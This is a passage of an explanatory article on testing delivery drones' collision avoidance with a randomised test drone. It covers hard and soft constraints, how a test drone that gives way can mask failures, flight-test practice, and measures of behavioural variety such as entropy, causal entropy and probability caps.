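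The drones also take turns to move, whereas real aircraft move at the same time. When two drones in neighbouring cells fly towards each other at the same time, they can swap cells and meet at the border without ever being in the same cell at the end of a step. This can't happen when they take turns, because the first to move would enter the other's cell and the collision would be obvious. Games with simultaneous moves can represent the swap, but they are harder to learn from data. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives the first method with guarantees for learning a broad class of these games, but it assumes that one learner controls both players. An agency can't fully meet that assumption, because it can tell the delivery drone which houses to visit, but dictating how the drone avoids traffic would spoil the test.

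Each run has a fixed maximum length, and the computation does not cover what happens afterwards. A policy could meet every requirement and still leave the drones in neighbouring cells, heading towards each other, when the run ends. The agency would need a separate procedure for bringing them home.

The grid is probably the crudest of these simplifications. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the Wingcopter 198 would cover about 1.2 kilometres in a 33-second step. If cells were that wide and the model counted any two drones in the same cell as colliding, it would report a collision between drones a kilometre apart in one cell but miss drones a few metres apart on either side of a border. Smaller cells would reduce these errors, but the model would need more states and more steps.

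The 2021 experiments also assume that the test drone always reaches the cell it is heading for, whatever the wind. *DARSY* (2026), a software tool, replaces this assumption with measurements. For each cell and each command, it uses one batch of sample flights to choose a set of cells where the drone may end up, and an independent batch to estimate an interval for the probability of each. It counts any flight that ends outside the chosen cells as a failure, so gaps in the data make the computed policy look worse than it is.

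## What do the no-collision and coverage requirements demand?

Once it has a world model, the agency can state exactly what it wants from the test drone. Each requirement consists of a set of acceptable runs and a minimum probability that a run belongs to that set. The minimum is 1 for avoiding collisions and 0.8 for visiting the four houses in ten minutes.

### A ban without exceptions

Write σ for the test drone's policy and τ for any policy that the world model allows the delivery drone. The hard constraint is then:

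Pr(no collision | σ, τ) = 1 for every τ

The agency has to choose one σ that works against every τ, including one that steers at the test drone whenever it can. Each run has a limited number of steps, and each step has a limited number of outcomes, so there are finitely many possible runs. Avoiding collisions with probability 1 therefore means that no run that can occur under σ contains a collision.

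Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues enforce the ban before they compute the rest of the policy, by working backwards from the end of the run. They take every situation that could arise, including the number of steps left, and mark it as lost if the drones have collided. Then they go back one move at a time:

- If the delivery drone moves next, the situation is lost when any of its moves could lead to a lost situation.
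- If the test drone moves next, the situation is lost only when every one of its moves could lead to a lost situation.

The method deletes the lost situations and every move that could lead to one. A single pass is enough because the number of steps left always falls, so no situation can occur twice. The test drone can then choose any remaining move without ever violating the no-collision requirement. If the starting situation is lost, no policy can satisfy the requirement.

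Suppose the delivery drone is at a house and the test drone could move into the next cell on the loop. The delivery drone may leave the house in either direction, so it could fly into that cell on its next move and collide with the test drone. The test drone therefore may not make the move.

Fremont and Seshia do a similar calculation with numbers. For each position, they count how many different successful runs the test drone can still produce whatever its opponent does. When the test drone moves next, they add up the counts of the possible next positions. When the opponent moves next, they take the smallest of those counts. A position with a count of zero is lost.

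### When no policy can satisfy the ban

Suppose the delivery drone could fly anywhere on the 7 × 7 grid from the 2021 experiments instead of following the loop. The test drone starts at (0, 0) and the delivery drone at (4, 4). Each drone has to move one cell every turn, and the test drone goes first. The delivery drone can then always catch the test drone within seven steps.

The delivery drone starts four columns and four rows away from the test drone and wins by keeping those two gaps equal. If the test drone retreats along a row or column, the delivery drone follows in the same direction. If the test drone comes closer in one direction, the delivery drone closes the gap in the other, so every approach permanently shrinks both gaps. The test drone starts in a corner with no room to retreat and gains one cell of room with each approach, so it can make at most three approaches and three retreats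 before its next move puts it within the delivery drone's reach.

If the test drone is also allowed to hover, it can escape by dodging around a block of four cells, but it might never reach a house. Fremont and Seshia require the other drone to stay out of the five central cells, which keeps the required places reachable and gives the test drone somewhere the other drone can't hit it.

An agency can't prevent collisions by barring the delivery drone from the houses it is supposed to serve. The four-house test has to rely instead on the assumption that the delivery drone stays on its loop and turns only at houses.

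### The cost of a soft ban

For their experiments, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues moved the collision ban into the soft constraint and combined it with the coverage requirement, so a run succeeds only if the test drone visits all four houses without crashing. With a threshold of 0.8, up to a fifth of runs may fail, and all of those failures could be crashes. A policy that crashed in a fifth of its runs would crash at least once in a 16-run campaign with probability 97%.

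This may be acceptable in software, but not with real aircraft. Problems with only soft constraints are also generally harder to compute, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues note, because their compressed models are larger. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep the ban hard, provided the model leaves the test drone enough room to move.

### How giving way can hide a failure

The test drone's policy rules out collisions with any drone that behaves as the world model allows. That includes a delivery drone that has no detect-and-avoid system and flies round its loop as if it were alone. A delivery drone with a working system will never collide with the test drone either, if it also stays within the model. A perfect record is therefore equally likely for both, so it gives the agency no reason to think that the delivery drone it is certifying can avoid anything.

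This is the main difficulty with the proposal. A test drone that always gives way can hide a delivery drone that never does.

Imperfect avoidance has a weaker version of the same effect. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report estimates for TCAS, the warning system that airliners carry. It reduces the risk of a collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both do and their pilots follow its instructions. Imagine 1,000 encounters that would all end in collisions without it:

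| | Other aircraft has no TCAS | Other aircraft has TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft under test has no TCAS | 1,000 collisions | 125 |
| Aircraft under test has TCAS | 125 | 16 |

TCAS cuts collisions by a factor of about eight in either column. But if the other aircraft also has TCAS, testers need roughly eight times as many encounters to see the same number of failures. A test drone with a hard ban on collisions is an extreme case, since no number of encounters within the model would produce one.

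If the test drone gives way, it can also make a good delivery drone appear unsafe. According to Katz and colleagues, two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn left or both turn right, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. TCAS-equipped aircraft coordinate by radio: the first to choose a maneuver transmits which maneuvers the other should avoid. Without a similar link, the test drone might dodge into the space the delivery drone was about to use.

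Wang and Wu (2020), in *Detect-and-Avoid*, describe a similar case from NASA flight tests, although the other aircraft was not trying to avoid anyone. A right turn seemed to offer the drone a way clear, but the other aircraft kept turning and blocked that escape route.

### Scoring separation

An agency could record how close the drones come instead of relying on collisions. In the NASA tests, the drone lost separation if it was within 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of the other aircraft at the same time. Aviation also uses a smaller threshold, the *near mid-air collision*, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Katz and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions. These distances suit crewed aircraft, and researchers have proposed smaller ones for small drones.

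Near misses are more common than collisions, so they provide more information. But the distance between two drones depends on both of them. If the test drone keeps a kilometre away, even a blind delivery drone will have an excellent separation record. So the agency also has to record which drone acted, when, and whether this solved the problem.

Wang and Wu scored their encounters in this way. A drone's remote pilot followed guidance from a detect-and-avoid system, and a manoeuvre counted as effective if the alert had cleared by its end. Of the 66 encounters they analysed, 36 passed. Six failed because the pilot acted so late that the system had already switched to guidance for regaining separation. Another 14 failed because the pilot chose a heading that the system had marked as unsafe, nine because of errors in predicting the flight paths, and one because of a mix-up between heading and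 course. The closest distances alone would not have separated these causes. If a drone avoids traffic automatically, the agency would still want to know whether it detected the other aircraft late or chose the wrong response.

### Making the other aircraft hold its course

Flight testers usually avoid the masking problem by not letting the other aircraft give way. In *Sense and Avoid Characterization of the Independent Configurable Architecture for Reliable Operations*, Consiglio, Duffy and colleagues (2019) flew a small eight-rotor drone against a fixed-wing drone that followed a programmed rectangle at 20 metres per second and did not react. The routes would have kept the drones 500 feet apart even if neither manoeuvred. The researchers chose these routes and the avoidance system's settings so that the system would still predict a loss of separation and have to act.

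The offset keeps the flight paths far enough apart that the test is safe even if the aircraft doesn't dodge. The NASA tests that Wang and Wu analysed used a gap of 500 feet vertically, or 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 metres) to the side when the vertical gap was smaller. *Operational Overview for UAS Integration in the NAS Project Flight Test Series* (Valkov, Sternberg and Marston, 2018) describes earlier tests with a minimum vertical gap of 200 feet. In the last minute before the closest point, the crews had to abort if an aircraft strayed more than 0.1 nautical miles sideways or 50 feet towards the other. The other aircraft's pilot was not supposed to follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) that conflicted with the agreed abort procedure, unless they seemed to concern an aircraft outside the test.

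These rules can fail. Valkov and colleagues report that one aircraft came within a nautical mile and 500 vertical feet of the drone, although its pilot couldn't see the drone. The run should have stopped before then.

A large offset can also spoil the test, because the drone may correctly find nothing to avoid. In some of Valkov and colleagues' flights, a 400-foot gap was too large to trigger the alerts they wanted to study. NASA solved this in the later tests by raising the vertical alert threshold from 450 to 4,000 feet. That worked for research, but a regulator who did the same would be testing a delivery drone with different settings from those it will have in service. For a drone that flies no higher than 400 feet, even a 200-foot gap takes up half the available height.

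The same caution limits aviation tests in general. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes two Cessnas that simulated a loss of safe separation while keeping safety margins, with strict limits near their closest point of approach. Katz and colleagues say developers use such flights to find problems and check their simulations, not to prove that a system is safe enough. The developers of ACAS Xa, the intended replacement for TCAS, flew 279 scripted encounters in their two main rounds of such flights.

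### Giving way at the last safe moment

Another possible solution is to use the backward calculation to determine how long the test drone can wait before giving way. The test drone can safely hold its course until the next move along its route is one that the calculation deleted. It then has to give way. The ban on collisions allows the test drone to wait this long but doesn't require it, so the agency would have to add a rule that the test drone must follow its planned route until the next move along it is unsafe.

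If the delivery drone has moved aside by then, it has shown that it can avoid traffic. If it hasn't, the test drone dodges, and the agency records a failure without a crash. The extra rule would give the test drone fewer choices in close encounters, so its behaviour there would vary less.

The last safe moment must come after the point at which a good delivery drone would have acted. Consiglio and colleagues simulated systems that gave up to 25 seconds' warning of a loss of separation. In head-on flights, their two drones approached each other at 30 metres per second, so 25 seconds corresponds to 750 metres. In a model with 33-second steps, the whole avoidance manoeuvre could happen between two of the test drone's decisions, so this remedy needs a much finer model.

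It also needs a model that limits when the delivery drone can turn. Otherwise, the test drone may have to give way before the delivery drone has any reason to act.

### Virtual aircraft and replayed flights

A simulated aircraft can hold its course until impact. In 2003, the US Air Force tested software that takes control of a fighter at the last instant to avoid a collision. According to its article *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*, engineers first flew a single aircraft against targets simulated on the ground. The simulator sent the targets' positions over the same kind of data link that real aircraft would use, and the fighter manoeuvred as though they were there. The team then flew two F-16s at each other, starting with a large miss distance that they planned to reduce as they gained confidence.

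A regulator could follow the same sequence. The simulated test drone would not have to avoid collisions, so it could expose a delivery drone that never gives way. NASA calls simulated traffic "constructive" if it follows a scripted route and "virtual" if a person flies it. A test drone with a computed policy would fit neither category, since it would react to the delivery drone without a pilot.

How well this works depends on how the delivery drone detects traffic. Virginia Tech's *Drone integration efforts lead to industry first* (2024) describes a prototype that picks up the Remote ID messages that other drones broadcast. To test a drone like that, an agency could send it messages for a nonexistent aircraft, preferably at a closed site. A camera needs a visible object to detect. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports outdoor tests of a camera-based system against real drones, with two runs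 for each arrangement.

Bypassing the sensor can also hide a fault. In the NASA tests, the drone's radar could not track aircraft consistently, so the team imitated a working sensor by filtering position broadcasts. This let them study the avoidance guidance, but the results did not show that the drone could have detected the other aircraft by itself.

The agency could also take the log of a real run and simulate what would have happened if the test drone had held its course. The log is reliable only until the test drone gave way, because after that the delivery drone would have seen a different situation and might have acted differently. To simulate the rest of the flight, the agency needs the delivery drone's avoidance software, which the manufacturer would have to supply. Consiglio and colleagues connected their system to a simulated drone and autopilot, tried a wide range of settings,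 and used the flight tests to check the results. Wang and Wu fed recorded positions back into the alerting software, which is simpler but shows only the moment when the drone should have reacted.

None of these methods is enough by itself. The virtual aircraft and the replay can show what the delivery drone does when no other aircraft gives way, while flights with a real test drone check that its sensors and controls work outdoors. Waiting until the last safe moment makes the real flights much more informative, but I expect an agency would introduce this gradually, as the Air Force did with its miss distances.

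### What counts as passing

The agency has to write a pass mark before the campaign begins. It needs at least two standards, because a delivery drone could pass either one alone by behaving badly. A drone that lands whenever another aircraft appears will keep its distance but deliver nothing, and a drone that ignores traffic may deliver everything on time. One possible set of rules is:

| What happens in a run | How the agency counts it |
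|---|---|
| The drones collide | The campaign stops. Either the world model was wrong or one of the drones malfunctioned |
| The test drone has to dodge at its last safe moment | Avoidance failure, if the delivery drone was supposed to give way |
| The drones lose separation | Avoidance failure, if timely action by the delivery drone would have prevented it |
| The delivery drone keeps clear but delivers late or gives up | Delivery failure, if it falls short of its solo flights by more than a stated margin |
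| The test drone misses a house | No mark against the delivery drone, but the run still counts |

The rules depend on who has right of way. If the test drone comes up from behind, a delivery drone that keeps flying steadily may have done nothing wrong. The agency also has to count runs in which the test drone fails to finish its round. The delivery drone may have caused the failure by getting in the way, so excluding those runs would discard some of the most useful evidence.

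Some runs will still be unusable. Wang and Wu excluded 24 of the 90 encounters in which the drone was supposed to manoeuvre, because of improper alerts or data problems. FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports that the team in the Air Force programme achieved 343 successful simulated collision runs in 586 attempts. With so many exclusions, a tester could easily discard unfavourable results without meaning to. The agency should list the permitted reasons for exclusion in advance and accept only reasons unrelated to the delivery drone's performance.

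### Four houses, with probability 0.8

The coverage requirement has the same form as the ban on collisions, with a lower threshold. If T is the time limit and *p* the required probability, it is:

Pr(the test drone reaches all four houses within T | σ, τ) ≥ *p* for every τ

To meet this requirement, the test drone has to remember which houses it has visited. One mark per house, either "visited" or "not visited", is enough, and the four marks have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The order of the visits doesn't matter. If it did, the test drone would have to distinguish 65 histories, from no visits to the 24 orders of visiting all four houses.

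The 0.8 in the 2021 example is the probability, at the start of each run, that the test drone will complete its round. It doesn't mean that exactly 80% of the runs in a campaign will be complete. If 16 independent runs each have a probability of 0.8, the average number of complete runs is 12.8, and the chances are:

| Complete runs out of 16 | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 10 | 0.97 |
| At least 13 | 0.60 |
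| All 16 | 0.03 |

An agency that saw only nine complete runs should therefore suspect that something was wrong with its model. The figure of 0.97 holds even if the delivery drone changes its behaviour from run to run, because the guarantee of at least 0.8 applies to each new run whatever happened in the earlier ones. This requires the delivery drone to stay within the model and the test drone to make fresh random choices each time. The figure does not cover a strong wind that the model leaves out, which could ruin a whole afternoon's runs.

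The requirement allows the test drone to miss the same house in every incomplete run. An agency that cared about a particular house, perhaps one with a difficult approach, would have to set a separate minimum for it. Fremont and Seshia set a stricter requirement that their drone visit all four places in every run. They use the soft constraint to discourage repetition, by requiring that, with probability at least 3/4, the drone does not visit any of the four places twice.

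### Visiting places without meeting anyone

A test drone can visit every house without testing the delivery drone. If both fly round the loop in the same direction, four cells apart, each reaches all four houses without coming near the other. The ban on collisions even favours such a run, because it is safe.

The starting positions in the 2021 experiments happen to create one meeting between the drones. The test drone needs four moves to reach its nearest house, at (2, 2). If the delivery drone moves one cell per step and doesn't turn back, it reaches the same house on its fourth move. The test drone has to delay its arrival to avoid a collision, so its quickest safe round takes at least 12 moves instead of ten. The requirements don't guarantee any other meeting.

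The kind of encounter matters as well as the number. Two drones may meet head-on, cross at an angle, fly the same way with one overtaking, or arrive at one house together. The correct turn differs between head-on and overtaking encounters, and Katz and colleagues say the correct turn is less clear when paths cross. A delivery drone could therefore handle one kind of encounter well and another badly. Consiglio and colleagues flew head-on and right-angle encounters. The NASA tests used five angles, along with aircraft that turned, climbed or descended.

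The agency could add encounters to the coverage requirement by having the test drone record more marks. For example, the test drone could record a head-on encounter when the drones are on the same straight stretch, no more than three cells apart, and flying towards each other. A "same house" encounter could mean that both drones are one move away from the same house. One mark for each of the four kinds of encounter and each of the four houses would give 256 possible combinations, and the model would also need to include each drone's latest direction of travel. The requirement might then be to visit all four houses and have at least one head-on encounter, with probability at least 0.8.

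The definition should describe how an encounter begins, not how close the drones come. The test drone has to meet its requirement whatever the delivery drone does, and if only close passes counted, good avoidance by the delivery drone would make the test drone fail. The test drone's approach also has to leave the delivery drone a way to avoid a collision. Requiring every kind of encounter in a single ten-minute run would probably be too much, so an agency might prefer to set a minimum share for each kind across the campaign.

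Some encounters need a better model, no matter how the agency words the requirement. If both drones move one cell per step, neither can overtake the other, and a flat grid can't represent aircraft climbing or descending. In Consiglio and colleagues' tests, though, the fixed-wing drone flew twice as fast as the drone it was approaching.

A computed policy has an advantage over a script in timing the encounter. Consiglio and colleagues needed several trials to get the timing right, because the two aircraft missed each other if they launched the drone too early or too late. They had to keep adjusting for the wind and the avoidance settings. A test drone that responds to the delivery drone's position could correct its timing during the run.

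The agency could draw on the *encounter models* that Katz and colleagues describe to decide which encounters to require. These are statistical models of how aircraft behave when they come near each other. Researchers built the models for crewed aircraft from radar records, including nine months of data covering much of the continental United States. For small drones they have also used maps of infrastructure, and for new kinds of aircraft with too little data they rely on expert judgement. A regulator of delivery drones may also have to start with expert judgement, then revise its list as it learns from real traffic which encounters are common.

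## How can variety of behaviour be measured and required?

To write a randomness constraint, an agency needs a way to measure how varied a policy is. Researchers have proposed several measures, and which of two policies counts as more varied can depend on the measure used. A high score on the best-known measures doesn't guarantee that any particular kind of encounter will happen.

### Reasons to vary the flights

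A program that returns a single safe round has to pick it somehow, perhaps by always trying north before east. Every run would then reflect a preference the agency never asked for. Fremont and Seshia recommend randomness partly because it reduces such systematic bias and partly because it is an easy way for a robot to cover more of a space.

Variety also limits the effect of errors in the world model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues warn that a policy that relies too heavily on a quirk of an idealised model may perform poorly in practice. If the model leaves out the gusts at one corner, a test drone that always flies through that corner will have trouble in every run, while one that varies its route will have trouble in only some.

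Manufacturers also find it harder to rehearse for a test that keeps changing. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with a device that fully activated their emission controls during standard test cycles and switched off key parts of them in normal driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) missed this partly because it relied on those cycles, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General (2018). After the fraud came to light, the EPA (2015) told manufacturers to expect extra tests under conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. Random flights have a similar purpose, although a drone might still recognise that it was being tested.

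### A cap on the probability of any single flight

Fremont and Seshia's randomness constraint is a cap, *d*, on the probability of any single flight. With σ and τ again standing for the two drones' policies, the constraint is:

Pr(w | σ, τ) ≤ d for every flight w and every τ

As in the earlier example with binary strings, a tighter cap requires more variety. With a cap of 1/5, the test drone needs at least five different successful flights, and in general a cap of *d* requires at least 1/*d*.

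The test drone must have that many flights available whatever the other drone does. Fremont and Seshia illustrate this with a game in which two players take turns to raise a counter by one, lower it by one or leave it alone. The counter starts at zero, each player has two turns, and the first player must keep it between −2 and 2. The worst opponent can limit the first player to four possible games, so the cap can't be lower than 1/4. The first player would also like the counter to end at zero or above, but the worst opponent can leave only one game where that happens. If it has to happen half the time, that game must be played half the time, so the cap can't be lower than 1/2.

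The surveillance drone could vary its flights far more. The lowest cap it could meet on the probability of any single flight was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², which requires at least 450 billion possible flights. Under that cap, the chance that a 100-run campaign repeats a flight is below one in 90 million. But two flights count as different even if they differ by a single move, so the flights in a campaign could still be very similar.

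### Entropy and the cap can disagree

Entropy measures how surprising a policy's flights are on average. If the policy flies route *w* with probability *p*(*w*), its entropy in bits is:

H = Σ p(w) × log₂(1/p(w))

A route chosen with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, and one chosen with probability 1/1,024 carries ten. The entropy of a policy that chooses among *N* routes ranges from zero, if it always flies the same route, to log₂ *N*, if it chooses every route with equal probability.

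The cap depends only on the most common route, whereas entropy depends on all of them. Suppose policy A flies one route half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 512 others. Its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 bits. Policy B chooses evenly among 32 routes, so it has only 5 bits, but it repeats itself much less:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 5.5 bits | 5 bits |
| Probability of the most common route | 50% | 3% |
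| Chance that two given runs are identical | 25% | 3% |
| Different routes expected in 16 runs | 9 | 13 |
| Different routes expected in 100 runs | 49 | 31 |

An entropy minimum of 5.2 bits would accept A and reject B, while a cap of 1/20 would do the opposite. The better choice for the agency depends on the length of the campaign. B produces more different routes in a short campaign, the two produce the same number at about 50 runs, and A produces more after that. An agency that can make only a few dozen real flights therefore has more reason to want a cap. Any policy that meets a cap of 1/32 also has at least 5 bits of entropy, but an entropy minimum of 5 bits doesn't guarantee a cap of 1/32.

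*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses two measures of variety to account for repetition. Both take the average number of positions at which two sequences of actions differ. The first compares only distinct sequences, while the second counts each sequence as often as it occurred. If policy A's routes all differed by about the same amount, it would score well on the first measure and about a quarter lower on the second.

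### Why the measure must not condition on the future

A run also contains the delivery drone's moves and chance events such as gusts of wind. If the agency calculated the entropy of the whole record, these would add to the total even if the test drone never varied its moves. The agency needs to know how unpredictable the test drone's moves are to someone who knows what else happened.

Ordinary conditional entropy assumes that this person knows everything else that happened in the run, including events after the move in question. Causal entropy assumes knowledge only of events up to that point. If Aₜ is the test drone's move at step *t* and Sₜ is the situation in which it makes that move, then for a run of *n* steps:

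Ordinary: H(A | S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁, S₁…Sₙ)

Causal: H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ | A₁…Aₜ₋₁, S₁…Sₜ)

The formulas differ only in the last subscript, but the difference matters when the delivery drone reacts to the test drone. Suppose the test drone chooses at random whether to pass on the left or the right, and the delivery drone then moves to the other side. The delivery drone's response reveals the test drone's choice, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero. The causal entropy is one bit, because the response comes after the choice and can't be used to predict it. Under ordinary conditional entropy, the test drone would therefore score lowest in encounters where the delivery drone responds to it, which are the ones the agency most wants.

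Only the test drone's choices add to causal entropy. In an example from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, an agent chooses between two equally likely moves, and half the time it then faces a second such choice. The causal entropy is 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. The opponent affects this total only by changing how often the second choice arises. Their randomness constraint requires a minimum causal entropy against every delivery drone policy that the world model allows, including one that steers the test drone into situations where it has few options.

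### When chance satisfies the cap

The cap on the probability of any single flight doesn't distinguish variety the test drone chooses from variety due to chance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give an example in which one path has a probability of 1/*n* whatever the agent does, so the cap can't be lower than 1/*n*. Chance also keeps the probability of every other path at or below 1/*n*, so every policy meets the tightest possible cap, even one that never varies the agent's behaviour.

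The same could happen with a drone in the wind. Suppose the test drone always responds to each situation in the same way, but at three points in a run a gust pushes it into one of four cells with equal probability. There are then 64 equally likely flights, so the drone meets a cap of 1/64 even though its causal entropy is zero.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a related flaw in earlier work on lane changes and household power use. That work capped the probability of indefinitely long sequences, but chance makes any one such sequence so improbable that the cap had no effect. The researchers also argue that the cap leads to policies that are too optimistic about chance events, so a test drone would complete fewer of its rounds for the same amount of randomness.

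These problems disappear if the model has no chance events. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that for any two-player game, each cap has a matching minimum entropy, and some policy can meet the cap exactly when some policy can reach that minimum. Policies A and B can still cause disagreement, because the result doesn't imply that every policy with enough entropy meets the cap. In these games, the algorithms for both versions spread the flights as evenly as the opponent allows, so an agency can use either version. If its model includes chance events, it needs causal entropy.

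### What neither measure guarantees

A policy can satisfy a cap and a minimum entropy without ever flying head-on at the delivery drone. On the 7 × 7 grid from the 2021 experiments, the test drone has 50 ways to spend its first six moves within two cells of its starting corner and finish in that corner. It can pick one at random, then fly round the houses in the same direction as the delivery drone, two cells ahead. Unless the delivery drone turns back, the test drone will visit all four houses within 16 moves.

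The delivery drone would encounter almost the same thing in every run, even though no flight has a probability above 2% and the policy has 5.6 bits of entropy, more than either A or B. A longer run with room for twelve wandering moves would allow 6,250 such flights without improving the test.

The agency in the four-house scenario wants the test drone to be as unpredictable as possible, which would rule out this policy because it leaves so many other routes unused. But maximum entropy is biased in a subtler way, because it favours kinds of behaviour that can be done in more ways. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, by Gittis, Vin and Fremont, gives the example of a patrolling robot that can go through either of two rooms, with a million paths through the larger room and a thousand through the smaller one. If the robot chooses evenly among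 all the paths, it enters the smaller room about once in 1,000 patrols. An intruder can then predict which room the robot will enter, which is all they need to know, even though its exact path is unpredictable.

The test drone might rarely approach the delivery drone head-on. If it did so in only one flight in 1,000, a campaign of 16 flights would have a 1.6% chance of including a head-on approach.

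### Minimum shares for named kinds of flight

Gittis and colleagues solve the two-room problem by giving every path a label, such as the room it goes through, and requiring variety across labels. Their definition has four parts:

- Every path satisfies the hard constraint.
- The average cost of a path, such as its travel time, is at most *c*.
- Each label has a probability between λ and ρ.
- Within label *i*, each path has a probability between αᵢ and βᵢ.

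The third part guarantees a minimum share for each kind of behaviour, which neither the cap nor entropy does. It also limits the number of labels to between 1/ρ and 1/λ. With four kinds of encounter, for example, the minimum share can't exceed a quarter. Each label needs at least 1/βᵢ paths, and the average cost has to stay within the limit.

One test of this approach used a simulated delivery robot that had to drop off packages and recharge at one of three stations. The 6 × 6 map had a river with one easy crossing and two hard ones, and it allowed roughly ten million routes. Without labels, the robot always charged at the station near the main road, because those routes cost less. It did so even though no route could have a probability above 1 in 100,000, which meant it was choosing among at least 100,000 routes to that station.

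Gittis and colleagues then required each station's share to be between 30% and 40%, and maximised entropy within those limits. The robot used the three stations almost equally, but its average cost rose from 8.7 to 21.4. The labels may not account for all of this increase, since the first version minimised cost while the second maximised entropy within a cost limit of 30. Computing the labelled policy took over seven hours on a 64-core machine, and the computation for an 8 × 8 map did not finish within 24 hours.

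Minimum shares don't guarantee variety within each label. Another of their examples has two labels, each with one low-cost path and 1,000 high-cost ones. A policy that chooses with equal probability between the two low-cost paths gives the labels equal shares, but its entropy is only one bit. A policy that uses the high-cost paths in half its runs can have about seven bits without exceeding the cost limit. An agency should therefore require minimum shares and then maximise entropy, as Gittis and colleagues did for the charging stations.

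Regulators of self-driving cars already specify the kinds of situation that must be tested. European Union rules from 2022 set out a minimum list of tests for automated vehicles, including other vehicles cutting in at various distances and speeds, a pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h. The approval authority chooses the combinations of speed, lane curvature and other details, so the manufacturer can know the kinds of test without knowing the exact details of each. The authority must record these choices so that the test set-up can be repeated. An agency using a test drone that flies randomly could likewise save the flight log of each run and replay the test drone's route later.

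### Minimum shares for the test drone

Gittis and colleagues' method doesn't yet handle an opponent, which they leave to future work. This is a problem for the four-house test because the delivery drone helps determine what kind of encounter occurs, so the agency can't label the test drone's routes in advance.

The agency could avoid this problem by computing four policies, one for each kind of encounter (head-on, crossing, overtaking and arriving at the same house). Under each policy, the test drone would have to visit all the houses and produce that kind of encounter with probability at least 0.8, and otherwise be as unpredictable as possible. The agency could use the 2021 method unchanged, provided that the world model allows all four kinds.

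Before each run, the agency would pick one of the four policies at random. Each kind of encounter would then have a probability of at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 per run, and the chance that a 16-run campaign contained no head-on encounter would be at most 2.8%. If the agency instead planned four runs with each policy and shuffled the order, that maximum would fall to 0.16%, but a manufacturer who kept count could predict the last few runs.

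### Does more variety find more faults?

The evidence that varied tests find more faults is mixed. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) selected varied inputs for a C program with deliberately planted faults. The selected sets were 27 to 45% smaller than random sets that found the same share of the faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared two measures of variety on neural networks. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults in all 30 set-ups, but standard deviation had one in only ten.

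*Learning How to Search* (2021), however, found that more varied sets of tests were no more likely to detect a bug in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, because many of the bugs appear only with very specific inputs. A delivery drone could have a similar fault, such as failing only when another aircraft approaches a house from one particular angle. Varying the test drone's route in general would be unlikely to find it.

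For self-driving cars, whether more varied tests contain more failures depends on the measure of variety and the set of tests. Neelofar and Aleti (2023), in *Towards Reliable AI*, used 28,964 simulated scenarios for Baidu's Apollo driving system and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. From each set they drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios, with failure rates between 5% and 75%, and checked whether the more varied samples contained more failures.

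An entropy measure of the scenarios' features had a strong positive correlation with failures in the first set but a negative one in the second. A measure based on the distance between scenarios did better, but its correlation was not consistently significant. Only the area that the failures covered on a two-dimensional map of the scenarios had a strong, significant correlation in both sets. A tester can calculate that area only after finding the failures, so it can't be used to set a requirement beforehand.

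Neelofar and Aleti fixed the number of failures in each sample and then measured its variety, so a regulator can't learn from their study whether deliberately choosing varied scenarios finds more failures. They also measured the entropy of the scenarios' features, so their results don't directly apply to the causal entropy of a test drone's moves.

The closest evidence for drones comes from the contest in which entrants place obstacles in a simulated drone's path. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* reports results under the 2025 rules, which counted a test as critical if the drone came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. One entrant had the highest diversity score on two of the three missions, but only two of its 17 tests were critical. Another had much lower diversity scores, between 0.42 and 0.57, but 40 of its 60 scored tests were critical. The comparison is a little unfair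 because it is easier for a small set of tests to be diverse. The paper's own method had diversity scores of 0.85 to 0.94 and 58 critical tests out of 60, which shows that varied tests can also find failures.

In 2026, the contest began to score the variety of the obstacle layouts separately from the variety of the drone's flight paths. The organisers measured flight path variety as the average distance between each path and the one most similar to it. The method from *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* produced the most varied layouts on all three missions, but its flight paths ranked third for variety on one mission and fourth on the other two. One possible reason is that its fairly small obstacles may have pushed the drone only slightly off course.

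In the four-house test, causal entropy measures the variety of the test drone's moves, but the test drone could fly hundreds of different routes while the delivery drone did the same thing every time. An agency should also measure how much the delivery drone's path varies and how many kinds of encounter occur. If the delivery drone hardly reacts, the test drone may have stayed too far away, or the delivery drone may have failed to notice it.

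Some recent studies of self-driving cars measure the variety of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) groups similar failures into clusters and counts the clusters, and *SimFusion* (2026) reports how many kinds of failure its tests covered and how evenly. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares the combinations of scene and action that led to each violation. These measures are useful for comparing test methods on a system that often fails. But a good delivery drone may not fail during its test campaign, in which case the agency could count only the encounters.

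## How is a policy that meets all three requirements computed?

Both the 2018 and 2021 versions of control improvisation work backwards from the end of the run. The 2018 version counts how many successful flights are still possible from each situation. The 2021 version computes how unpredictable the test drone can still be at a given success rate, which lets it handle chance events. The two have much the same structure, but the 2018 version is easier to follow.

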